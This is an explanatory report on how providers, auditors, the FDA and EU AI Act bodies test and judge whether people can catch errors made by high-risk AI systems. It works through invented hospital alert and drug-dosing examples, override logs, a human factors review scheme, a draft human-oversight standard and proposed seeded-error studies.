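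The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Its report relied on preliminary accident reports, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed in the press release that the report does not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore doesn't show how the crews would have responded without the extra alerts, but it does show that Boeing's tests could not have established this.

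Testing more pilots would not have helped, because they would all have faced the same incomplete scenario. Boeing would have had to simulate the cause of the failure instead of only one of its effects. The same applies to the hospital alert. Suppose the link to the laboratory fails and the software uses old blood test results. It might miss several patients at once, while error messages appear on other screens and doctors phone the ward to ask for results. The company would learn little about how doctors would handle such a failure from a test in which the software misses one patient, without any warning, on an otherwise normal ward.

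The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### Bringing the evidence closer to work

A provider can make its simulation more realistic by giving users a normal workload, running the session for a whole shift and letting the AI be right for hours before it makes a mistake. It should trigger that mistake with a likely cause, such as a broken data link. This costs more than a one-hour test with six patients, so it makes sense to reserve it for the failures that could do the most harm. A full-shift session still can't reproduce the habits that people form over months.

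In a silent trial, the software runs on live data but nobody on the ward sees its output. The company then compares the software's predictions with what happened to the patients. It might find that the hospital alert misses 30% of deteriorating patients instead of 20% because busy nurses enter vital signs late. A silent trial also supplies real mistakes to use in simulations. It can't show how nurses respond to alerts, since they don't receive any.

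The silent trial is best run before anyone starts using the software, because the alerts can change what happens to patients. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient gets treatment in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the alert would then look like a false alarm in the data.

The hospital can then introduce the software one ward at a time, in random order. Wards still waiting for it provide a comparison group during the same months, which the Polish study lacked. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of this type in four stroke centres. The AI tool tested there detects blocked arteries on brain scans, and it shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. The trial included 243 treated patients, enough to measure the time saved but not to establish whether they recovered better. A staged introduction also limits the harm if the provider's test was misleading,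 provided the hospital decides beforehand which results would lead it to stop.

A provider has good reason to repeat its user test when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the model makes, even if regulators don't require it. If the old model missed patients with slow breathing and the new one misses patients with kidney failure, results from a test with the old mistakes are now weak evidence of safety. The provider could keep some old cases for comparison, add mistakes that the new model makes, and recruit new participants, who won't remember the answers. It also has reason to test again if the software stays the same but hospitals start using it with half as many nurses.

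### What logs can establish

Once the software is in use, the easiest figure to collect is how often users override it, but one can learn almost nothing about safety from that figure alone. In each of the invented hospitals in the table, pharmacists override 50 of every 1,000 recommendations from dosing software.

| Hospital | Wrong doses recommended | Wrong doses overridden | Right doses overridden | Wrong doses accepted |
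|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 32 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 49 | 19 |

Hospital A's pharmacists catch nearly all the errors. Hospital B's pharmacists seldom override a correct dose, but the software is so often wrong that 60 errors get through. Hospital C's pharmacists do no better than if they overrode 5% of recommendations at random. A higher override rate could likewise mean more careful pharmacists, worse software or a hospital policy that isn't built into the software.

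Changes in the override rate are more useful as a reason to investigate. If overrides fall by half in three months and the software hasn't changed, the hospital should find out whether pharmacists have learned when to trust it or have stopped looking. An audit would have to cover overridden doses as well as accepted ones, preferably without the auditor knowing what the pharmacist decided. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes override rates as a possible safety indicator but says researchers still have to test the idea.

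Override logs can also miss a system's worst failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses could not notice these rates because they see alerts one patient at a time. An override log might have shown that they dismissed many alerts, but it would have contained nothing about the patients the model missed, because there was no alert to override.

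Incident reports have a similar weakness, because they cover only harm that someone noticed and connected with the software. If a user accepts an error and no harm follows, it may never be reported. An increase in reports may only mean that staff have become more willing to report. But incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, as the two 737 MAX crashes did, and a provider can include those failures in its next simulation.

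A log may not show whether a person had a real chance to intervene. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a record can answer a yes-or-no question about a particular event only if it labels the recorded events in terms of the relevant legal category and shows the relation between them that the answer depends on. A record that lacks either can't settle the question, though it may still give reason for suspicion.

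Suppose the dosing software's log shows that it recommended a dose at 02:14:05 and that user 312, a pharmacist, approved it at 02:14:11. This proves that someone pressed a button, but not that they could have stopped the dose. To prove that, the log would also have to show that user 312 had the authority to reject doses at that moment, and how long the software waited before releasing the dose. If it released every dose automatically after eight seconds, the pharmacist had no reasonable opportunity to check the patient's chart. Protecting the log against tampering wouldn't add the missing information.

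Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Janssen argues that a log could meet this requirement and still be useless as evidence that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. The Act doesn't prescribe a format for these records, so providers have to decide what to include.

Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A record containing it may still be incomplete or false, and it doesn't show whether the pharmacist looked at the chart. The argument also rests on constructed examples. Janssen plans to give three expert panels different kinds of records and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but has not yet reported results. Janssen accepts that if panels with bare logs did as well as panels with fuller records, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

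The criterion also excludes statistical properties of a system's behaviour, such as whether pharmacists catch a high enough share of wrong doses. Even a complete and accurate record of every approval isn't enough to determine this unless someone also establishes which doses were wrong.

### What would settle the question

The most direct way to check whether tests predict behaviour at work is to measure the same people in both settings. Pharmacists could take the provider's test with planted errors, as in similar studies. Over the following months, the hospital could plant a few wrong doses in the working system, with a separate safeguard to stop them reaching patients. Researchers would then compare how many errors the pharmacists caught in each setting, and how many correct doses they challenged.

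The pharmacists would have to agree beforehand to unannounced errors, which might make them somewhat more alert than usual. To limit this effect, the hospital would have to plant errors rarely, so the study would have to cover many doses. With 100 planted errors, a hit rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If one dose in 500 contained a planted error, reaching 100 errors would take 50,000 doses, so several hospitals would probably have to take part.

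Such a study of one product would show how far its test had overstated or understated performance at work. Researchers would have to repeat it with many products to learn whether tests generally predict performance. Suppose hit rates were usually about 20 percentage points lower at work than in the test, and the products that did best in the test also did best at work. Regulators could then accept test results but require a higher score to allow for the drop. If test scores bore no relation to performance at work, user tests would still be worth running to find misleading labels and confusing screens, but a provider couldn't use a test's hit rate as evidence that people will catch errors in practice.

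Measuring skill loss requires a longer study. Researchers could randomly choose which hospitals get the software first and measure how well staff at all the hospitals work without it, before the introduction and every six months afterwards. If performance without the software fell only where staff had been using it, providers and hospitals would have to repeat their tests regularly, even when neither the software nor the workplace had changed.

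## How regulators and auditors decide whether the evidence is enough

In the United States, an FDA reviewer decides whether the results of a medical device's user testing are good enough, and may get a full report or only two paragraphs. In the European Union, the provider makes this decision itself for most high-risk AI outside regulated products.

### The FDA's four decision points

Since 1 August 2026, the FDA has applied new guidance that helps companies work out how much evidence about users to include in medical device submissions. According to the agency's notice, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the guidance does not bind the agency or companies, and companies can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

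A company answers up to four questions, which the FDA calls decision points:

- Point A: Is this a change to a device the FDA has already authorised? A company can also answer yes for a new device if it reuses evidence from one of its own products with a similar interface. If the answer is no, it goes straight to point C.
- Point B: Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1.
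- Point C: Does the device have critical tasks? For a modified device, the company asks whether the change adds a critical task or affects an existing one. If not, the submission is in Category 2.
- Point D: Should the FDA see a new validation test, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing risk controls? If not, the submission is in Category 2, and otherwise in Category 3.

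Fiala and Maiorana illustrate the categories with examples from the guidance.

| Example | Answers | Category | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection algorithm in software that finds lesions in the digestive tract | A yes, B no | 1 | A conclusion and a short summary |
| Larger reservoir in an implanted infusion pump | A yes, B yes (new labelling), C no | 2 | The same, plus a description of users, training, interface and known use problems, and reasons for sending no test |
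| New single-use blood lancet with a retracting blade | A no, C yes, D no | 2 | The same as for the larger reservoir |
| Touchscreen tablet in place of the pump's monochrome programmer | A yes, B yes, C yes, D yes | 3 | A full report with a new validation test |

Using the lancet involves critical tasks, but the FDA doesn't ask for a test because the interface is simple and similar products have been sold for many years. The pump's new touchscreen is complex, and users are known to have made errors with this type of device.

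A device's category determines what a company submits to the FDA, but it doesn't change what the company should test. Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. The FDA recommends that companies keep their human factors records even if they don't submit them.

The hypothetical hospital alert would almost certainly be in Category 3 because it is a new device with critical tasks, and the FDA's slides list monitoring as a feature of complex interfaces. FDA reviewers would therefore read about the three nurses who misunderstood "No alert".

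### Discretion at point D

Fiala says companies have the most discretion at point D. According to Maiorana, they should weigh the three factors together with others, such as users' familiarity with the device, and no factor always comes first. Interface complexity is the deciding factor in one of the guidance's examples, and a history of errors in cleaning the device for reuse is a primary factor in another. The FDA doesn't automatically exempt any type of device from human factors work or automatically require it for any type.

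According to FDA Law Blog, the 2022 draft put every submission with a yes at point C into Category 3, but the final version lets a company argue that the FDA doesn't need to see a test even though its device has critical tasks. The guidance doesn't settle whether a long record of safe use could outweigh a complex interface, a question raised on the blog. A company that is unsure can ask the FDA before it submits.

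The blog also predicts that some scrutiny will move to inspections. A footnote in the guidance notes that quality rules require companies to validate their designs, which the blog interprets as allowing inspectors to look more closely at human factors records. Reviewers may also ask for test results that a company left out. The blog reports from experience that reviewers expect to see these results, so companies should have them ready. The FDA now asks every applicant for a category on its electronic form, which could even lead to more testing.

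Moving scrutiny to inspections saves time for makers of simple devices and lets inspectors examine records that a reviewer would never have received. But hospitals may have used the device for years before an inspection. Point D is therefore reasonable for a lancet but riskier for an AI system whose users have to notice its mistakes, because a lack of reported accidents doesn't show how many mistakes users accepted.

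### When only the algorithm changes

Lesion-detection software is a hard case for this procedure. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, it draws attention to images during an endoscopy to help doctors find abnormal lesions. The FDA (2023) placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and made it subject to special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device.

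The FDA's sample statement for an improved algorithm has only two paragraphs. The first concludes that intended users can use the device without serious use errors, and the second that the change requires no further risk controls. FDA reviewers would presumably still see results for the algorithm itself elsewhere in the submission, but no results for doctors using it.

A better algorithm can lead to more missed lesions if doctors become less watchful, as some invented figures show. Suppose doctors confirm every lesion the software marks. The old version marks 90% of lesions and doctors find half of the rest on their own, so they miss 5% overall. The new version marks 94%, so doctors miss only 3% if they still find half of the rest. But if they come to rely on the software so much that they find just one in ten of the unmarked lesions, they miss 5.4%. Doctors miss more lesions with the new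 version than with the old one if they find fewer than one in six of those it leaves unmarked.

That would be a very large drop in vigilance for a modest upgrade, so on average the FDA is probably right that such a change is safe. A change in the kind of error is more worrying. The new version might be better at finding common raised growths and worse at finding flat ones. If it marks 70% of flat lesions instead of 80%, and doctors find only a fifth of those it leaves unmarked, the share of flat lesions they miss rises from 16% to 24%. Overall accuracy could still improve if flat lesions are rare. Point B doesn't cover the pattern of the AI's errors.

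Point B also gives companies an odd incentive to tell users less. Suppose the company behind the hospital alert retrains its model so that it misses 12% of deteriorating patients instead of 20%. Its instructions say the software misses about one in five, so the company has to change the labelling. As with the pump's larger reservoir, that takes the company past point B, and it has to consider whether the change affects a critical task. A competitor whose instructions give no figure has nothing to correct and can stop at Category 1.

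The FDA could fix this by adding a question at point B about whether the AI now makes different mistakes, or makes the same ones at a noticeably different rate. A company that answers yes wouldn't always need a full validation test. For the lesion software, the company could show endoscopists recorded procedures containing lesions that the old version marked and the new one misses, and compare how many lesions they find with each version.

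### Who checks the evidence in the EU

The AI Act's conformity assessment procedure, by which a provider shows that a system meets the legal requirements before sale or use, depends on the type of system. The European Union's amending Regulation of July 2026 rewrote the rules for regulated products in Article 43 but did not change the article's first two paragraphs, which cover the systems listed in Annex III.

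Most systems on that list, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications, go through internal control. The provider checks its own quality management and technical file against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. Before the sale, nobody outside the company has to read a usability report or check that one exists.

Biometric systems on the list, such as face recognition at a distance, are the exception. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national authority to assess products, must assess the system. If the police or an immigration authority will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

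AI in regulated products goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which involves a notified body for most medical software that carries any risk. Under the amended Article 43, this assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and the provider's quality management. Annex VII of the Act lets the notified body demand more evidence or further tests, and requires it to run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It could therefore require a provider to test dosing software with pharmacists and include some wrong doses. But the Act doesn't oblige it to do so, and a body staffed mainly by engineers might not think of it.

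Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The amended article keeps that option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those standards don't exist yet. Machinery is no longer covered by this system and will get equivalent AI requirements in its own law by August 2028.

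| Route | Example | Who reads a usability report before release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, Category 3 | New hospital alert | FDA reviewers |
| FDA, Categories 1 and 2 | Improved lesion-detection algorithm | Nobody outside the company, unless the FDA asks for the report |
| EU, internal control | Software that ranks job applicants | Nobody outside the company |
| EU, biometrics | Face recognition at a stadium | A notified body, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards and chooses internal control |
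| EU, regulated products | Drug-dosing software | A notified body, where product law involves one and the file contains a report |

Under the amended Article 11, providers must write the technical file clearly enough for national authorities and notified bodies to assess the system. The article doesn't mention deployers, so a bank that buys credit-scoring software gets the instructions for use but has no right under Article 11 to see how users performed in tests. The bank would have to negotiate for those results in its contract.

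After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand the file, investigate, and order the provider to fix or withdraw the system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through that authority, so an equality body that suspects that a hiring tool produces discriminatory results could see what the provider knew about recruiters' errors. For some systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the same company or group, the Commission's AI Office is in charge instead. If a national authority asks it to intervene, the AI Office should say within four months whether it will.

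Market surveillance gives a provider some reason to keep good evidence even when nobody checks it before the sale. That reason is stronger the more often authorities ask for files, but there will be little record of how often they ask until the duties start. Complaints may also be slow to arrive, because a rejected applicant rarely learns that a recruiter approved a faulty ranking.

### The draft standard on human oversight

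Harmonised standards could supply the criteria that the Act leaves out. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

The first harmonised standard under the Act was published in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it fully and still sell dosing software whose errors pharmacists usually miss.

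The standard that matters most for safe use is the draft prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. Human oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency, according to the Serbian standards body ISS, but now has its own. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Later that month, the European Parliament's research service still listed all the AI standards except the one on quality management as under development.

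DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft but publishes the contents list for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires. For some of these headings, the table gives the questions an auditor would need the full wording to settle.

| Heading | What the wording has to settle |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Whether the provider must measure how long people take to intervene, and whether an average is enough |
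| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What the provider must do if nobody could react in time |
| Overload and conflict | Whether there is a limit on how many cases or alerts one person handles |
| Limitations on residual risk, under measures left to the deployer | How much risk a provider may leave for the deployer to control |
| Testing for automation bias | Whether the provider must test users, how many outputs should be wrong, and what result counts as a failure |
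| Instructions for use | Whether anyone must check that readers understand them |
| Technical documentation | Whether the file must contain results from users |

Some of the draft's headings are encouraging. A clause on reaction time could expose the problem with the invented insulin pump, whose stop button the nurse often reaches too late. The draft distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously, which place different demands on people. It has separate clauses for overriding an output, reversing one and bringing a system to a safe state.

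The most important heading is probably "Testing for automation bias", because it is separate from the clause on awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* warns that providers may treat the legal duty as a matter of notification, and a mandatory test would prevent that. But the clauses on awareness, testing and interpreting outputs all start on page 21 of the draft, so the testing clause must be shorter than a page, whereas the requirements for remote biometric identification take up about two. A short clause could still refer to a detailed method elsewhere, but it has little room to set out sample sizes, error rates and a pass mark itself.

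Comments on the draft may not improve the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to speed up AI standards by skipping the formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive result, a decision they describe as exceptional and temporary. They would then deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for prEN 18229-3, the published standard could still lack a pass mark in its testing clause, even if a hospital pharmacist pointed out the omission in September. But providers would have a standard sooner, and a mediocre one might be better than none if the next version follows quickly.

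A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission must verify that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, as the European Ombudsman has pointed out. That check matters because, if the standard asked only for a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, a provider that wrote the paragraph could claim the presumption, and an authority would have to show why it wasn't enough. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

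An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being developed. Langer and colleagues list it among the standards that could guide tests of human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a November 2025 draft titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", with comments open until 16 February 2026. Guidance normally recommends rather than requires, so an auditor could use it to ask better questions but could hardly fail a provider for ignoring it. It also wouldn't create a presumption of conformity in the EU unless CEN and CENELEC adopted it and the Commission cited it.

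### Following the argument through a file

Until there is a good standard, an auditor can look in a provider's file for a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For the dosing software, the claim might be that hospital pharmacists catch enough wrong doses to make the residual risk acceptable. The evidence is what pharmacists did in a test. The argument might include the points that the participants resembled the software's real users and saw realistic errors. A file can contain an ambitious claim and hundreds of pages of evidence but little argument connecting them.

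Before opening the provider's risk analysis, the auditor should write down the five worst things that could happen if someone misused the software or trusted it too much. If one of them isn't in the analysis, the provider probably never tested for it. An auditor who reads the provider's list first is more likely to miss the same risks the provider missed.

Seven questions cover most of the connections between claim and evidence. The table applies them to two invented files for competing dosing products.

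| Question | Weak file | Strong file |
|---|---|---|
| Were the participants the right users? | 12 of the company's own staff with pharmacy degrees | 72 hospital pharmacists from eight hospitals, a third of them newly qualified |
| Did they do the right tasks? | Enter a patient, find the override, press stop | All critical tasks, including deciding whether to approve a dose |
| Did they use the final version? | Version 2.1, but the company sells 3.0, with a new model and dose screen | Version 3.0 in the final tests, and only a printing fault corrected since |
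| Did the AI make errors? | No, every recommended dose was right | Yes, the model's own past mistakes, at 20% and at 2% of doses |
| Did the company explain the failures? | Two people entered pounds instead of kilograms through "lack of attention" | Most missed errors concerned patients with poor kidney function, whose test result was on another screen |
| Did it test the guidelines? | Participants signed a form saying they had read the 140-page manual | It gave a one-page card to half of one group |
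| Did it justify the residual risk? | "Acceptable, because a pharmacist checks every dose" | It compared expected errors with those under hospitals' present method |

The weak file would do well on many checklists, but none of the 12 participants saw a wrong dose. Even if the test had included errors, its results might not apply to the current system, because the company has since replaced both the model that makes the errors and the screen on which pharmacists would have to spot them.

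Its explanation of the weight errors is also inadequate. "Lack of attention" describes the participants and doesn't identify anything the company could change. An auditor should ask what the weight field looked like, whether the unit appeared next to it, and whether the software accepted a weight of 180 kilograms without a query. The justification of the residual risk is circular because it relies on the pharmacist's check, which the company needed to test.

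The auditor can find most of these problems within an hour by comparing a few details. The version number in the test report should match the version on sale. The participants' job titles should match the intended users in the instructions. The test protocol should state how many outputs were wrong, and it should be dated before the results, so that the company can't have chosen its success criteria afterwards.

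The strong file takes longer to judge. In the first test, 30 pharmacists together caught 168 of 240 wrong doses (70%). Of the 72 they missed, 45 were for patients with poor kidney function. The company moved the kidney result next to the dose and repeated the test with 30 other pharmacists, who caught 204 of 240 wrong doses (85%) and challenged 8% of the right ones.

The one-page card made almost no difference. Pharmacists who had it caught 86% of the wrong doses, and those without it caught 84%. The company still supplies the card but doesn't count it as a reduction in risk. An auditor should trust the rest of the file a little more because the company reported a result that didn't help its case.

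The company then had 12 more pharmacists check 200 doses each. Only 2% of the doses were wrong, as in practice. The pharmacists caught 34 of the 48 wrong doses, or 71%. At these rates, about six wrong doses per 1,000 would get past the pharmacist. The company found that nine per 1,000 reach patients under the present method, so it concludes that the software is an improvement.

The auditor should still question that conclusion. With only 48 wrong doses, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 56% to 83%, so between three and nine wrong doses per 1,000 could get through. The software may be no better than the current method. The true range is wider, because each pharmacist judged several of the wrong doses. The company also has to count correct doses that became wrong after a needless challenge.

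A notified body could reasonably ask for more data before it approves the software. With about 110 wrong doses and the same hit rate, the range would narrow to between four and eight per 1,000. At the realistic error rate, the company would need to check about 5,500 doses to include that many wrong ones. It has already checked 2,400, so the remaining 3,100 would take another 155 hours at three minutes each. That is a modest amount of work for software that many hospitals will use, and the company would know exactly what it has to show.

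A company under internal control has to ask itself the same questions. It should give the file to someone who neither designed nor sells the system and who can delay the release. That person still works for the company but won't be defending their own work.

### Independence, thresholds and publicity

The FDA and the EU differ more on who judges the evidence than on how much is enough. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA deals only with medical products, while most of the systems under EU internal control are in areas such as hiring, credit and education.

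| | FDA review | EU notified body | EU internal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Government staff judge a test that the company ran | The provider usually chooses and pays the body, which must be independent of it | The provider judges its own test |
| Threshold | No numerical limit on use errors, but benefits must outweigh the residual risk | The provider's own metrics and thresholds, and a residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | The same as for a notified body |
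| Publicity | Summaries of many decisions, but not normally the full test report | Normally no test report | Instructions for use in a public EU database for most systems, but no test report |

Independence matters most for judgements that honest people can disagree about, such as whether a participant skipped a check because of a bad label or because the patient was a mannequin. A company under pressure to release its product will tend to choose the explanation that doesn't require changing it. FDA reviewers don't have that incentive. A notified body has some interest in keeping its customers, though it also risks losing its designation if it approves bad files. Under internal control, nobody outside the company checks its judgement at this stage.

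None of the three has a numerical threshold for how well people must catch errors. A single threshold wouldn't suit all high-risk AI, because missing an overdose is far worse than missing an error in a ranking of summer interns. But regulators could set thresholds for narrow product groups once they have comparable results. For dosing software, they might require pharmacists to let fewer wrong doses through than under the present method, with the entire confidence interval below the present method's rate. Without such a rule, two reviewers could read the strong file and reach opposite conclusions, as the legal experts did when Marino and colleagues asked them to score the same credit system.

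The easiest improvement would be for providers to publish more about their tests. A single page could state who took part, how many outputs were wrong, how the provider chose those errors, and how many wrong and right outputs participants challenged. Hospitals and banks could then compare products, and researchers could spot implausible results. The page wouldn't disclose the model or its training data, though companies may object that it reveals weaknesses to competitors. A better objection is that companies would plant easy errors to get an impressive figure. Regulators could reduce this problem by having an independent laboratory choose the errors.

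### Testing the regulators

Nobody has shown that one of these regimes is better at keeping unsafe systems off the market. Comparing accident counts would not settle the question, because the regimes cover different products and many use errors are never reported.

A seeded-error study of reviewers would be more informative. Researchers could prepare 60 realistic files for medical AI, half of them sound and half with a serious flaw, such as a test that included no AI errors or a critical task that the provider left out. FDA reviewers, notified bodies and companies' own assessors would judge the same files, and the researchers would count how many flawed files each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected. If the companies' assessors did as well as the others, internal control would look much more defensible. But the study would not reproduce the commercial pressure those assessors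 face at work, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

Once the duties apply, market surveillance authorities could test how well internal control works. Instead of waiting for complaints, they could pick 100 systems at random and have outside experts check each file against the seven questions. If 40 had a serious gap, the share among all systems would probably be between 30% and 50%. That would be a strong argument for outside review before sale. If only five did, the share would probably be between 2% and 11%, and reviewing every file before sale might not be worth the cost and delay.

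The FDA could do something similar for point D. It could ask a random sample of 50 companies in Category 2 to run the validation test they had argued was unnecessary, and count how many tests revealed a serious use error that the company had ruled out. If one or two did, that would suggest that companies use their discretion well. If 15 did, the FDA would have good reason to ask for the test results before a product goes on sale.
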